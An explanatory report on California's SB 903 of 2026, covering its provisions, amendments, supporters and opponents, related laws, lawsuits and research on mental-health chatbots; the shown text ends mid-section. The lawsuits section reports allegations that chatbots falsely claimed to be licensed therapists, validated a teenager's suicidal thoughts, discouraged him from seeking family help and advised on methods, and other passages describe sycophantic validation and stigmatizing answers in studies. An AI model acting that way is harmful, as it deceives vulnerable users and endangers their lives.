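# How clinicians, AI developers and advocates responded to California's SB 903 on AI in psychotherapy

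## What SB 903 proposed and who took sides

State Senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat from San Diego, introduced California's Senate Bill 903 in January 2026. The bill would have stopped companies from offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots, artificial intelligence (AI) systems that talk in a human-like way and can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. It would also have limited what therapists, clinics and hospitals could let AI do in mental health care. The Legislature passed it almost unanimously at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. Among clinicians' groups, associations of psychologists and of family therapists sponsored the bill, while the state's medical association opposed it unless Padilla changed it.

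### The problem, and the laws already in place

The case for the bill began with a shortage of mental health providers. Nearly one-third of Californians live in an area with too few, according to *Senator Padilla Introduces Protections from Dangerous AI Therapy Products*, the press release from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla that announced the bill. Cost and stigma keep other people from getting care. Nearly half of US adults with mental health needs report some barrier to care, a figure cited in *SB 903* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a 1 July hearing.

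Many people who cannot get a therapist turn to a chatbot. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* reports that, by some estimates, one in eight teenagers and young adults uses chatbots for mental health advice. Much of this happens on general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which were not designed for therapy. But companies had also begun to sell "AI therapists", and Padilla's office named Wysa, Therabot and TherapistGPT among them. Several families had by then sued chatbot companies over the deaths or injuries of teenagers. The shortage of therapists helped both sides make their case, and opponents cited it as a reason to let AI tools do more.

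California had passed two laws on related issues in 2025. The first, AB 489, took effect on 1 January 2026. The state already reserved titles such as "psychologist" for license holders, but it was unclear whether those rules covered software or the companies behind it. AB 489 applied them to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system. The system's advertising and output may not use a term, letter or phrase implying that a licensed human is giving the care or advice. Each use counts as a separate violation, and the licensing boards can go to court to stop it.

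The second law, SB 243, was Padilla's own, and it regulates the operators of companion chatbots:

- Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI wherever a reasonable person might think otherwise.
- They must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including referral to a crisis line.
- With users they know to be minors, they must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, send reminders to take a break and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.
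- From 2027 they must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on suicidal ideation among users.

A person whom a violation harms can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The 2025 laws dealt with deception and crises. A company that plainly labeled its chatbot as AI but sold it as therapy arguably broke neither law, and neither governed how much of a patient's treatment a therapist could hand over to software. In April 2026, staff of the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in *SB 903* (2026) that concerns remained despite the recent legislation. The hospital and medical associations saw a smaller gap in the law because, in their view, licensing law already forbade psychotherapy by AI.

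### What the bill would have done

Padilla modeled the bill on a law that Illinois passed in 2025 and gave it the same title, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The text changed four times in the Legislature. The rest of this section describes the enrolled text, the final version that both houses passed, as GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) reproduces it. It also notes differences from the June version, which was the subject of most of the Assembly's committee debate.

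Almost everything in the bill depends on the term "psychotherapy services", which means services to diagnose or treat a person's mental health or substance use disorder. This definition is broad enough to include prescribing medication, as the Medical Board of California, which licenses physicians, pointed out. The board suggested limiting it to communication and interaction with the patient; its comments appear among the legislative analyses collected in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026). Padilla kept most of the broad definition but removed parts of the April text. The June text no longer covered services that "improve" a condition, and no longer counted emotional support, reassurance and empathy as psychotherapeutic communication. It defined psychotherapeutic communication as an interaction in a clinical or professional setting for the purpose of diagnosis or treatment, and general wellness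 advice fell outside that definition.

The bill's ban on chatbot therapy covered everyone, not only clinicians. No person or company could "advertise or otherwise purport to offer" psychotherapy delivered by a companion chatbot, and calling the chatbot a therapist was enough to break the rule. The April version had instead barred anyone from providing, advertising or offering psychotherapy, with or without AI, unless a licensed professional conducted it. The June version replaced that ban with the rule on companion chatbots but did not define "companion chatbot". The July amendments adopted the definition from SB 243.

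Inside mental health care, the bill left AI free for two kinds of work. Administrative support covers scheduling, billing and messages about logistics. Supplementary support covers tasks such as drafting progress notes, tracking a patient's progress and finding referrals. Neither may involve therapeutic communication with the patient. Beyond these, the bill listed five things that AI could not do "without review and approval by a licensed professional":

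- make therapeutic decisions;
- communicate with patients in any psychotherapeutic way, unless the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved or cleared the tool for that use and the tool complies with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law;
- produce a diagnosis, a treatment plan, the result of an assessment or a recommendation about therapy;
- detect what a patient is feeling or what state of mind they are in;
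- carry out triage or screening, which means assessing a person's symptoms to decide how urgently they need psychotherapy and what kind or level.

The June and enrolled texts differ most in this list. In the June text, a clinician's approval mattered only for the third item, so AI could not detect emotions or assess symptoms for triage even if a clinician checked the result. The July amendments moved the words about review and approval to the start of the list, so that they applied to all five items. An August amendment then exempted three tasks from prior review: suggesting that a person in distress see a professional, giving and scoring a standard questionnaire for a clinician to read, and handling appointments.

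The June text also had a drafting flaw. It restricted the "use of artificial intelligence" but defined that phrase as administrative or supplementary support. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noticed that the restrictions would therefore not cover a company that handed psychotherapy over to AI entirely. The July text deleted the definition and instead allowed AI to assist "only" with those two kinds of support.

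The bill's list of licensed professionals who could give the approval has eighteen entries. It includes psychiatrists, psychologists, clinical social workers, marriage and family therapists, counselors, school psychologists and psychiatric nurses. It also includes supervised associates and trainees, so a social work intern's approval would have counted. A physician qualified only by devoting a substantial part of their time to psychiatry, or by appearing to the patient to do so. A family doctor who screens patients for depression would seem not to qualify.

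The bill required consent only when AI recorded or transcribed a therapy session or a screening, a narrower rule than some summaries suggest. The provider had to tell the patient that AI was being used and why, and the patient had to agree. Consent could be spoken or written, but it had to be documented, and the patient could withdraw it. Accepting general terms of use did not count as consent, and a patient who refused kept all rights to care. The bill as Padilla introduced it was stricter and required written notice and written consent, according to *SB 903*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith.

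Under SB 903, clinicians were responsible for using AI appropriately and for anyone they supervised. An employer that required or authorized a tool was responsible for deploying it lawfully and for directing staff to use it lawfully. Unlike the June text, the enrolled text barred a board from disciplining a clinician for a violation that came solely from a feature outside the clinician's control, in a tool that the employer had required.

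The bill made AI in patient files subject to the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, the state's medical privacy law. It also barred companies from sharing, selling, storing or training models on therapy data "in a manner inconsistent with any applicable law". The April text had prohibited sharing, storing and training outright. The June amendments added the qualifier, after which the clause prohibited little that other laws didn't already prohibit.

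The enforcement provisions changed even earlier. Padilla's original bill let the Department of Consumer Affairs, which houses the state's licensing boards, impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The April amendments removed these penalties, and the enrolled text set no fine of its own. The amendments gave enforcement to the boards, which could seek injunctions, write regulations and use any other remedies they already had under the law.

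It was also unclear which board would pursue a company that holds no license and claims no particular profession. The California State Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses family therapists, social workers and counselors, raised this in May. Its staff reported in the board's *Bill Analysis* (2026) that the July text had not addressed it. They expected about 150 more complaints a year against the board's licensees but could not estimate the workload from companies. The August amendments let the director of the Department of Consumer Affairs choose the board in unclear cases.

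The bill did not apply to religious counseling, peer support from people with lived experience of mental illness or addiction, or public self-help material that is not presented as psychotherapy. It also exempted AI used solely for training or simulation, and research by academic or nonprofit institutions under the usual ethics rules, so a company's in-house trial would not have qualified. The June text also exempted any AI tool that the FDA had cleared or approved. Committee staff noticed that this made the narrower FDA exception in the list above redundant, and the July amendments removed the broader exemption.

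### From January to August 2026

The main steps, as the official history in LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) gives them, were these:

- 21 January: Padilla introduces the bill.
- 7 April: he amends it for the first time, before two Senate policy committees approve it on 13 and 20 April.
- 19 May: the Senate passes it, 39 to 0.
- 8 June: he amends it again, in the Assembly.
- 16 June and 1 July: two Assembly policy committees approve it.
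- 2 July: the amendments agreed with the second of those committees go into the text.
- 5 August: the Assembly Appropriations Committee puts the bill on its suspense file, a holding list for bills that may cost the state money, and releases it on 13 August.
- 21 August: the Assembly makes the last amendments, nine days before its floor vote.

Most organizations had taken positions on SB 903 well before the press coverage came. *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026) relayed an Associated Press report on 6 August, and the CalMatters story appeared while the bill was waiting in the Appropriations Committee. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 903* (2026) lists 36 supporters as of 14 May, along with six of the seven groups that eventually registered against the bill. By 1 July, the seventh opponent, TimelyCare, had registered, as had at least 43 of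 the 52 supporters on the final list.

Many of the letters respond to an earlier version of the bill. In the analysis for 1 July, the psychologists' and family therapists' associations were still describing the April wording, which banned anyone from "providing, advertising, or otherwise offering" psychotherapy without a licensed professional.

### Who took sides

In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organization that proposes it and campaigns for it, while its author is a legislator. SB 903 began with three sponsors: the California Psychological Association (CPA), the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists (CAMFT) and the California Behavioral Health Association, which represents organizations that provide care. The National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW) had joined them by mid-May. Some Senate analyses name the California Board of Psychology, a state regulator,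 instead of the CPA, but the Assembly's analyses and the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) all name the CPA.

The table gives the positions that the Assembly privacy committee had on record for its hearing on 1 July.

| Position | Kind of group | Organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Co-sponsor | Clinicians' associations | California Psychological Association; California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists |
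| Co-sponsor | Care providers | California Behavioral Health Association |
| Co-sponsor | Labor union | National Union of Healthcare Workers |
| Support | Mental health and addiction | Mental Health America of California; California Coalition for Behavioral Health; California Consortium of Addiction Programs and Professionals; County Behavioral Health Directors Association; California Association of Local Behavioral Health Boards and Commissions |
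| Support | Schools and parents | California State PTA; California Association of School Counselors; California Association of School Psychologists |
| Support | Labor | California Federation of Labor Unions; Engineers and Scientists of California, Local 20 |
| Support | Privacy, technology and community advocates | Oakland Privacy; TechEquity Action; Alliance for Children's Rights; California Pan-Ethnic Health Network; Power California Action |
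| Support | State licensing board | Osteopathic Medical Board of California |
| Oppose unless amended | Physicians and hospitals | California Medical Association; California Hospital Association |
| Oppose unless amended | Technology and business | TechNet; California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) |
| Oppose unless amended | Telehealth | ATA Action; Teladoc Health; TimelyCare |

No group on this list opposed the bill outright. "Oppose unless amended" is a formal bargaining position, meaning that the group will oppose the bill until its author makes stated changes. Later records are less clear about this distinction. The Assembly Appropriations analysis of 5 August describes TechNet and CalChamber as opposed, and only the hospital and medical associations as opposed unless amended. The two business groups might have hardened their position after the July amendments. The wording might equally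 be loose, since the privacy committee's staff had also called all four groups "opposed" in the summary of its own analysis, which registers them as "oppose unless amended". The Senate's final list, which CalMatters reproduces, puts all the groups under a single heading of opposition. It names the same seven groups on 1 October, so the July and August amendments won none of them over enough to come off the list.

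More groups backed the bill over the summer, most of them from organized labor. The Senate's list of 24 August adds nine supporters to those named earlier, including the state council of the Service Employees International Union, the food workers' union and three county or regional labor councils.

State regulators were more cautious than the professions they license. The California State Board of Behavioral Sciences voted in May to support the bill if amended, and after the July changes its staff still wanted written consent. The Medical Board of California was neutral in August, although the physicians' association opposed the bill as it stood.

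Opponents objected mainly to the bill's rules for clinics. The medical and hospital associations wrote that the bill would restrict AI tools for screening and scheduling. Teladoc and ATA Action, a telehealth lobbying group, wanted licensed clinicians to choose their own tools. In the letters that committee staff quoted, no opponent defended selling a chatbot as a therapist.

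## The ban on chatbots offered as therapists

After amendments in June, SB 903's ban was mostly a rule about marketing. It applied to advertising chatbot therapy or purporting to offer it, which included claiming that the chatbot was a therapist. Supporters often described a broader ban. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla, in *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, announced a ban on AI "providing or advertising" therapy, although the June amendments had removed the word "providing". The Medical Board of California made the same mistake in its August analysis.

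### Which claims and which chatbots

The clearest violation is advertising a companion chatbot as an "AI therapist" for depression. The clause has no exception for companies that disclose that the therapist is software.

The ban would apparently have covered licensed professionals too, including a psychologist who advertised a chatbot version of her own practice. In GovBuddy's copy of the enrolled text, the wording about review and approval by a licensed professional and the exception for tools that the FDA has approved or cleared appear only in the separate list of restrictions on AI in mental health care. Read literally, the bill would have let a clinic use an FDA-cleared chatbot with patients but not advertise it as therapy.

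The ban is less clear about claims made by the chatbot itself. Staff of the Assembly privacy committee read it as covering a chatbot that calls itself a therapist. But the ban applies to people and companies, and the text does not specify whether a company "claims" something when its chatbot says it mid-conversation, perhaps after the user has asked it to play a therapist. AB 489, the 2025 law on professional titles, is clearer because it covers an AI system's "functionality" as well as its advertising.

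CalMatters described a typical example, a chatbot character named "Psychologist" that presents itself as an expert in empathy and active listening. A notice in smaller type tells users that the character is AI and to treat everything it says as fiction. The company behind such a character could argue that it offers entertainment rather than a service "to diagnose or treat" anyone. A licensing board could answer that the bill makes no exception for disclaimers.

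If someone tells a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT that they feel hopeless and can't sleep, it might reply with sympathy and a breathing exercise. The ban does not apply to this conversation, however long it goes on, because nobody has advertised therapy or claimed to provide it. It was less clear whether the April text covered such conversations, because that version banned providing therapy and defined psychotherapeutic communication more broadly.

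ChatGPT might well still count as a companion chatbot. The definition depends partly on what a system can do, including whether it can meet a user's social needs, but not on what its maker designed it for. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, would therefore have had to be careful about promoting it for therapy.

A general-purpose chatbot that leads a user through weeks of exercises for diagnosed depression is a harder case, because that looks much like treatment. The ban would still require an advertisement or a claim, but another clause limited any company that "provides or facilitates psychotherapy services" to using AI for administrative and supplementary support. The bill did not specify whether a service "treats" a disorder because of what the company intends or because of what the user does with it, and whether the clause would have applied to OpenAI depends on the answer.

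CalMatters reported that companies sell subscription wellness apps as "pocket therapists" or "AI coaches". The first phrase describes the app as a therapist, but a company might have avoided the ban by using the second instead. Apps that pick from prewritten replies might have avoided it even if their makers advertised them as therapy, because a program must give "adaptive, human-like responses" to count as a companion chatbot.

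The California State Board of Behavioral Sciences worried that the ban could also cover apps that teach skills from cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a treatment that works on unhelpful patterns of thought. Therapists' clients use these apps between sessions. The board asked Padilla to consider explicitly allowing such apps under a licensed professional's supervision. In August its staff thought that the July text had not resolved the concern, unless the apps fell under the exemption for self-help materials.

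### The sponsors' safety argument

The psychologists' and family therapists' associations, the CPA and CAMFT, argued for the ban in a joint letter, which staff quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026). They wrote that AI tools lack the training, clinical judgment and ethical accountability of licensed clinicians, and that the tools work from "patterns in data and statistical associations", whereas therapy requires understanding a person's history, culture and risk. They also thought AI could not reliably recognize a crisis or the subtle cues that clinicians learn to detect. The spring version of the letter, in the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), put more weight on accountability. A clinician must uphold confidentiality, professional ethics and a duty of care, and the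 associations wrote that software cannot bear that responsibility in the same way.

Le Ondra Clark Harvey, who heads the California Behavioral Health Association, told lawmakers that chatbots without clear safeguards can give inaccurate information or mishandle a crisis, CalMatters reported. She said the difference between a clinician and an automated response can be "life altering".

Joy Alafia, CAMFT's executive director, was more concerned about what chatbots do in ordinary conversations. In her statement on the bill's final passage, she said the technology can miss emotional cues, worsen psychotic episodes or "simply provide validation versus providing true therapeutic guidance". If a patient believes that everyone is against him, a therapist will at some point question the belief, while a chatbot that agrees with him may strengthen it. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of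 California, Berkeley, told CalMatters that companies make money by keeping users engaged, and that praise and agreement keep them engaged.

Alafia also argued that the ban would prevent deception. In the May press release from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products*, she said that vulnerable people needed protection from "being misled into believing AI chatbots are qualified mental health providers".

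The American Psychological Association (APA) has given similar warnings. According to CalMatters, it considers chatbots neither a safe nor an effective replacement for therapy. In December 2024 it wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, about its "grave concerns" over entertainment chatbots that pose as companions or therapists. It argued that human-sounding chatbots can lead people to trust false information or follow advice from an unqualified source.

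These arguments vary in strength. The one about accountability applies however good the software is, because a chatbot has no license for a board to suspend, although families can sue the company behind it. The claim that chatbots miss crises may become outdated as models improve, and the passages that committee staff quoted from the letters included no figures for it. Supporters also said that AI cannot read eye contact or tone of voice, but a human therapist working by telephone cannot see the patient's eyes either.

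The sponsors also had a professional interest. CalMatters reported that Padilla and his supporters wanted to protect licensed professionals from displacement by AI, as well as protect consumers. That interest is a reason to look for evidence from people who do not compete with the chatbots, though it does not make the safety argument wrong.

### Whether the five products belong together

The joint letter named five products advertised or offered as "AI therapists": Therabot, Wysa, TherapyAI, TherapistGPT and "Abby-Your AI Therapist". The names TherapistGPT and "Abby-Your AI Therapist" contain the claim that the bill would have banned.

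Wysa is a less obvious fit for the ban. In their April analysis, staff of the Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development divided mental health apps into scripted apps and generative companions. They counted Wysa as scripted, along with Woebot, which its maker closed to consumers in 2025. Scripted apps often draw on professional advice and give replies that someone has checked in advance. The staff thought it unlikely that such an app would tell a user anything dangerous if licensed professionals had assessed its script. Generative companions such as Replika compose their own replies and let users design an avatar and define their relationship with it. The staff saw a risk that users would become intensely attached to these companions and that vulnerable users would be seriously harmed.

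The same analysis also warned that scripted apps do not always recognize a crisis and should only supplement mental health care. The distinction still matters for the sponsors' list, because an app that offers checked CBT exercises, sometimes between sessions with a human therapist, does not carry the same risks as one that generates its own replies.

The committee staff placed Wysa among apps that make no medical claims, while the sponsors listed it among products sold as therapists. Under the enrolled text, this disagreement would have mattered more than Wysa's safety record, because the ban depended on what a company claimed. The sponsors' list is fair as a complaint about marketing, at least for the products with "therapist" in their names, but not as a list of equally dangerous products. Neither the letter nor the press releases offered evidence about each product.

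### The lawsuits and the families

The best-known lawsuits involve chatbots that were not on the sponsors' list. The Assembly committee's staff described three of these lawsuits, and the accounts below are the families' allegations.

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024 after months of intense conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to AI characters. His mother's lawsuit alleges that one chatbot falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. In a second case, the parents of a Texas boy with autism, whom court documents call J.F., allege that his conversations with a chatbot made him aggressive and violent toward them and that he lost 20 pounds. They found that he had been talking to a fictional psychologist. When he asked what it thought of the conflict, it allegedly replied that it was as if his "entire childhood" had been "robbed" from him.

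The third lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user who died by suicide. It alleges that over several months the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from asking his family for help and advised him on methods.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the Setzer case and other cases that families had brought in Texas, Colorado and New York. The Raine case was still pending in July, according to the Assembly committee's staff. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how companies test companion chatbots and monitor their effects on children.

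Adam's mother, Maria Raine, testified for SB 903 before the Senate privacy committee on 20 April. In CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, Padilla introduces her as a licensed clinical social worker whose son died after prolonged interactions with an AI chatbot. Citizen Portal's *Sen. Padilla's bill would require a licensed clinician in the loop* (2026) gives a fuller account, but it is a machine-written summary that misspells her name and gets Padilla's first name wrong, so its quotations may not be exact. It reports that she told the senators "OpenAI killed my son" and said that Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024 for what one would expect of a hardworking teenager, but that it came to validate and escalate his suicidal planning.

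OpenAI has said it advises users who express suicidal thoughts to speak to a professional and directs them to resources such as the 988 crisis line. The company said about 1.2 million users share such thoughts each week, CalMatters reported.

Raine's testimony supports the sponsors' fear that a chatbot will validate users when it should intervene, but it is weaker support for the ban the Legislature eventually passed. By her account, Adam did not go to ChatGPT because someone had advertised it as a therapist, so a rule about advertising would probably not have changed what happened. The California law closest to his case is SB 243, which requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The two Character.AI lawsuits fit the ban better because in both, a character allegedly presented itself as a mental health professional.

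Other advocates focused more on the standard of care. The Children's Institute, a service organization that supported the bill, wrote that mental health treatment must stay in the hands of qualified professionals. Two days after Raine testified, a group of social work students started a petition, *Californians, Create Safeguards Against Chatbot Therapists! SB 903*. The students acknowledged that the shortage of providers was pushing people toward chatbots, but argued that these tools lack clinical judgment and put patients at great risk. They also wanted to end misleading advertising of "AI therapists".

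### Did existing law already forbid it?

The California Medical Association and California Hospital Association objected that California had already banned AI from delivering psychotherapy on its own, though they did not dispute the principle. In their letter of 9 June, *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), they argued that licensing law forbids anyone without the right license to provide or advertise a service that requires one. They wrote that a second prohibition was "likely duplicative" and could have unintended consequences for the licensing laws. They proposed striking parts of the section that contained both the ban and the restrictions on clinics. Their practical worry about those restrictions concerned screening and scheduling tools.

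Existing statutes give this argument a good deal of support. In California, diagnosing or treating a "physical or mental condition" without a license, or advertising to do so, is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in jail, or both. The Medical Board holds that only a licensed natural person may practice medicine and that AI may not diagnose or treat a patient. Separate laws forbid the unlicensed practice of psychology, family therapy, clinical social work and counseling. The Board of Behavioral Sciences can fine people up to $5,000 for unlicensed practice in the professions it oversees.

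But lawmakers wrote these statutes for human offenders. One, for example, lets a board order an unlicensed advertiser to disconnect the telephone number in the advertisement. In its 2024 letter, the APA warned that chatbots might fall outside licensing laws because they are not human. It thought there was a "compelling legal argument" that the same prohibitions should apply to them, but it did not say that they already did.

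AB 489 settled part of the question a year later. It would cover a chatbot that claims to have held a therapist's license since 1999, as in the Setzer allegations, and probably the "Psychologist" character too, because the state reserves that title for license holders. The law less clearly covers "Your AI Therapist." Customers can see from the name that no human is involved, so it does not imply care from a licensed person, and "therapist" alone may not be a reserved title, although "marriage and family therapist" is.

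To stop such a product under the older licensing laws, a board would have to show that the chatbot's conversations amounted to diagnosis or treatment, and that the company was therefore practicing without a license. Under SB 903, the advertisement would have been enough if the product was a companion chatbot. This would have been the ban's main addition to existing law, contrary to the associations' claim that the bill merely repeated it.

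The sponsors did not make this point in the letters that committee staff quoted. The Senate privacy committee's staff came closest to replying. They wrote that AB 489 had made it "crystal clear" that the rules on false claims to a license applied to AI, but that many mental health chatbots were still operating in a "legal gray area". They described SB 903 as an attempt to take the law further. However, they were analyzing the April text, which overlapped more with licensing law than the final text did.

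The associations' letter gave no example of an unintended consequence of the ban itself. One possibility is that a court would read a law against advertising AI therapy as a sign that providing it without advertising it was legal. The enrolled text made that reading harder to support, since it preserved every other remedy the boards already had.

Enforcement may have been a bigger problem than the wording of the law. The Board of Behavioral Sciences reported only a few complaints about AI in therapy over the past year, and the three it described were all about human therapists using AI. Meanwhile, companies were openly advertising "AI therapists." SB 903 would have made cases easier for the boards to prove without giving them a new fine to impose.

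Newsom signed a related bill, AB 1979, in the same season that he vetoed SB 903, as The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026) reports. The Board of Behavioral Sciences wrote in August, before the governor acted, that AB 1979 would bar AI from independently performing clinical functions that legally require a license. However, the bill dealt with health facilities, clinics and group practices, not companies that sell an "AI therapist" directly to the public.

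## What research shows about chatbots used for mental health

Supporters of SB 903 argued that chatbots endanger people in distress, while opponents argued that AI tools help people who would otherwise wait for care. Research gives some support to both claims, but largely for different products. Most trials that found a benefit tested therapy chatbots, which are built for mental health support. Dangerous replies were found mostly in studies of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The usage figures cited in the debate also mainly describe general-purpose chatbots.

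### What the usage figures count

The one-in-eight estimate for teenagers and young adults, which CalMatters repeated, almost certainly comes from *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025). In February and March 2025, the researchers asked 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 whether they had ever turned to generative AI for advice while "feeling sad, angry, or nervous", and 13.1% said yes. They worded the question plainly so that 12-year-olds would understand it, which means a student who asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam would count. The survey did not ask which chatbot people used, what advice they wanted or whether they had a diagnosis, so it measured something much broader than therapy.

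The estimate was already too low when lawmakers debated the bill. In a second survey, of 1,009 young people in November 2025, the share was 19.2% (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 2026). That is about the same as the 19.8% who said they had received counseling from a professional, according to RAND's press release, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). Some of the increase may come from the wording, because RAND's description of the later question adds "stressed" to the list of feelings. The share of users who sought advice at least monthly fell from 65.5% to 42.8%, so many of the new users may seek it only occasionally.

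Nearly two-thirds of the young users in the second survey had told nobody about their chatbot use. Respondents who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had nearly twice the odds of using a chatbot for advice. Many young people therefore seem to use chatbots alongside professional care, which complicates the argument that chatbots mostly serve people with no other help.

Surveys of adults give higher figures, partly because they count different groups. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help. The share was almost half among users in severe psychological distress. An earlier survey, *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, put the share at 24% of all surveyed adults.

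The Assembly privacy committee's staff stated that nearly half of respondents with mental health challenges had used a chatbot for psychological support, relying on another survey, reported in *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support* (Rousmaniere, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The survey covered only people who had an ongoing mental health condition and had used a language model in the past year, according to the abstract of the published paper, *Large Language Models as Mental Health Resources*. The 48.7% figure is therefore a share of people who already used AI, and the share of all people with mental health conditions is probably lower. The sample was also small (499 people, according to the news summary *Nearly half of U.S. users seek mental health support from AI chatbots*), which makes it weak evidence that ChatGPT may be the country's largest provider of mental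 health support.

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but warned that its estimates were rough. The Decoder multiplied this percentage by roughly 800 million users in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* to get the figure of 1.2 million users a week.

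The total covers all ChatGPT users, a group more than twice the population of the United States. It also seems to cover a narrower category than CalMatters' phrase "share thoughts of suicide", since a person can mention such thoughts without showing a plan or intent. Most importantly, it counts people who brought a crisis to ChatGPT, regardless of what happened next. Some may have received a dangerous reply, and others may have called a crisis line because ChatGPT suggested it.

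### Trials of therapy chatbots

The trials below mostly measure benefit with an effect size, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. With an effect of 0.4, the average chatbot user ends up better off than about 65% of the comparison group. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

The first well-known trial, published in 2017, involved 70 college students. Some used Woebot, a scripted and fully automated chatbot, and the others received an e-book about depression. After two weeks, the Woebot users had significantly lower depression. The Assembly committee's staff cited this result as early support for the idea of chatbot therapists. But a scripted program cannot improvise dangerous or perceptive answers, so the trial provides little evidence about chatbots that write their own replies.

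The staff also wrote that therapy chatbots produce effects about half as large as traditional CBT. Their footnote cites a post on a commercial blog, Build MVP Fast, rather than a study. Their source on Wysa was better. In that service evaluation, people who used Wysa's AI tools between sessions were three times more likely to complete their therapy, though motivated patients may have been more likely both to use the tools and to finish therapy.

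Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College, has the strongest evidence of the products on the sponsors' list of "AI therapists" whose published trials are discussed here. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, reports on 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression or generalized anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half got Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Some accounts give the trial's size as 106, which is only the Therabot group.

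Landes's *Therabot Trial Demonstrates Promising Mental Health Benefits in First AI Therapy Study* reported that depression symptoms fell by up to 51% among Therabot users. That percentage overstates the chatbot's effect, because people on the waiting list also improved. Compared with the waiting list, Therabot still had a large effect on depression, with an effect size of roughly 0.85 to 0.90. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported that users said they could trust Therabot about as much as a mental health professional.

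The Dartmouth team supervised Therabot far more closely than a company would supervise a consumer app. The team screened out people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis and ran a second model to detect crises. Clinicians read every message Therabot sent so they could correct bad advice. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) argued that these precautions weaken the trial as evidence for unsupervised chatbots. That is true, but the precautions also make the trial good evidence for chatbots that clinicians supervise.

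Therabot's developers made a similar distinction, writing that existing companion chatbots can be highly engaging but have not been trained or evaluated to treat clinical symptoms, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

In a 2026 pilot trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues assigned 147 adults to one of three groups for three weeks. One group used ChatMind, an app that offers a short, goal-focused form of therapy. Another talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and the third used neither. No clinician supervised the conversations, but ChatMind automatically sent users who mentioned self-harm to a helpline.

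Compared with the third group, depression scores fell by 0.47 standard deviations with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale. In the ChatMind group, 39% completed all their sessions, compared with 62% in the ChatGPT group.

The trial was too small to establish that the two chatbots work equally well, though the result is awkward for companies that sell specialized therapy apps. The participants were not seeking treatment, and the researchers excluded anyone already in psychiatric care. Many participants joined through a wellness app owned by ChatMind's parent company. The ChatGPT group used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired.

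Two reviews from late 2026 found smaller effects than the Therabot trial did. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten studies of CBT chatbots with 1,301 participants and found an effect of 0.40 on depression, though individual results varied a good deal. Eight studies with 1,161 participants showed practically no effect on anxiety. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, includes an analysis of 18 trials with 3,477 people that found effects of 0.26 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety, mostly over four to eight weeks.

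The summary of those 18 trials likens the chatbots' effect on depression to that of face-to-face therapy over a similar period, but the trials do not support that comparison very well. Most compared chatbots with waiting lists, books, information or no treatment. Two used "treatment as usual", which may have included some therapy, but none lists a course of face-to-face therapy as its comparison.

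### Tests of unsafe replies

The Stanford-led study by Moore and colleagues is the best-known case against using language models as therapists. To test for stigma, the researchers first gave models short descriptions of fictional people with depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence, then asked questions from a US attitude survey, such as whether the model would work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave stigmatizing answers 38% of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 75%. Neither showed stigma toward people with ordinary daily troubles. The researchers acknowledged that survey answers may not predict behavior, so this part of the study is only weak evidence that a chatbot would treat a patient badly.

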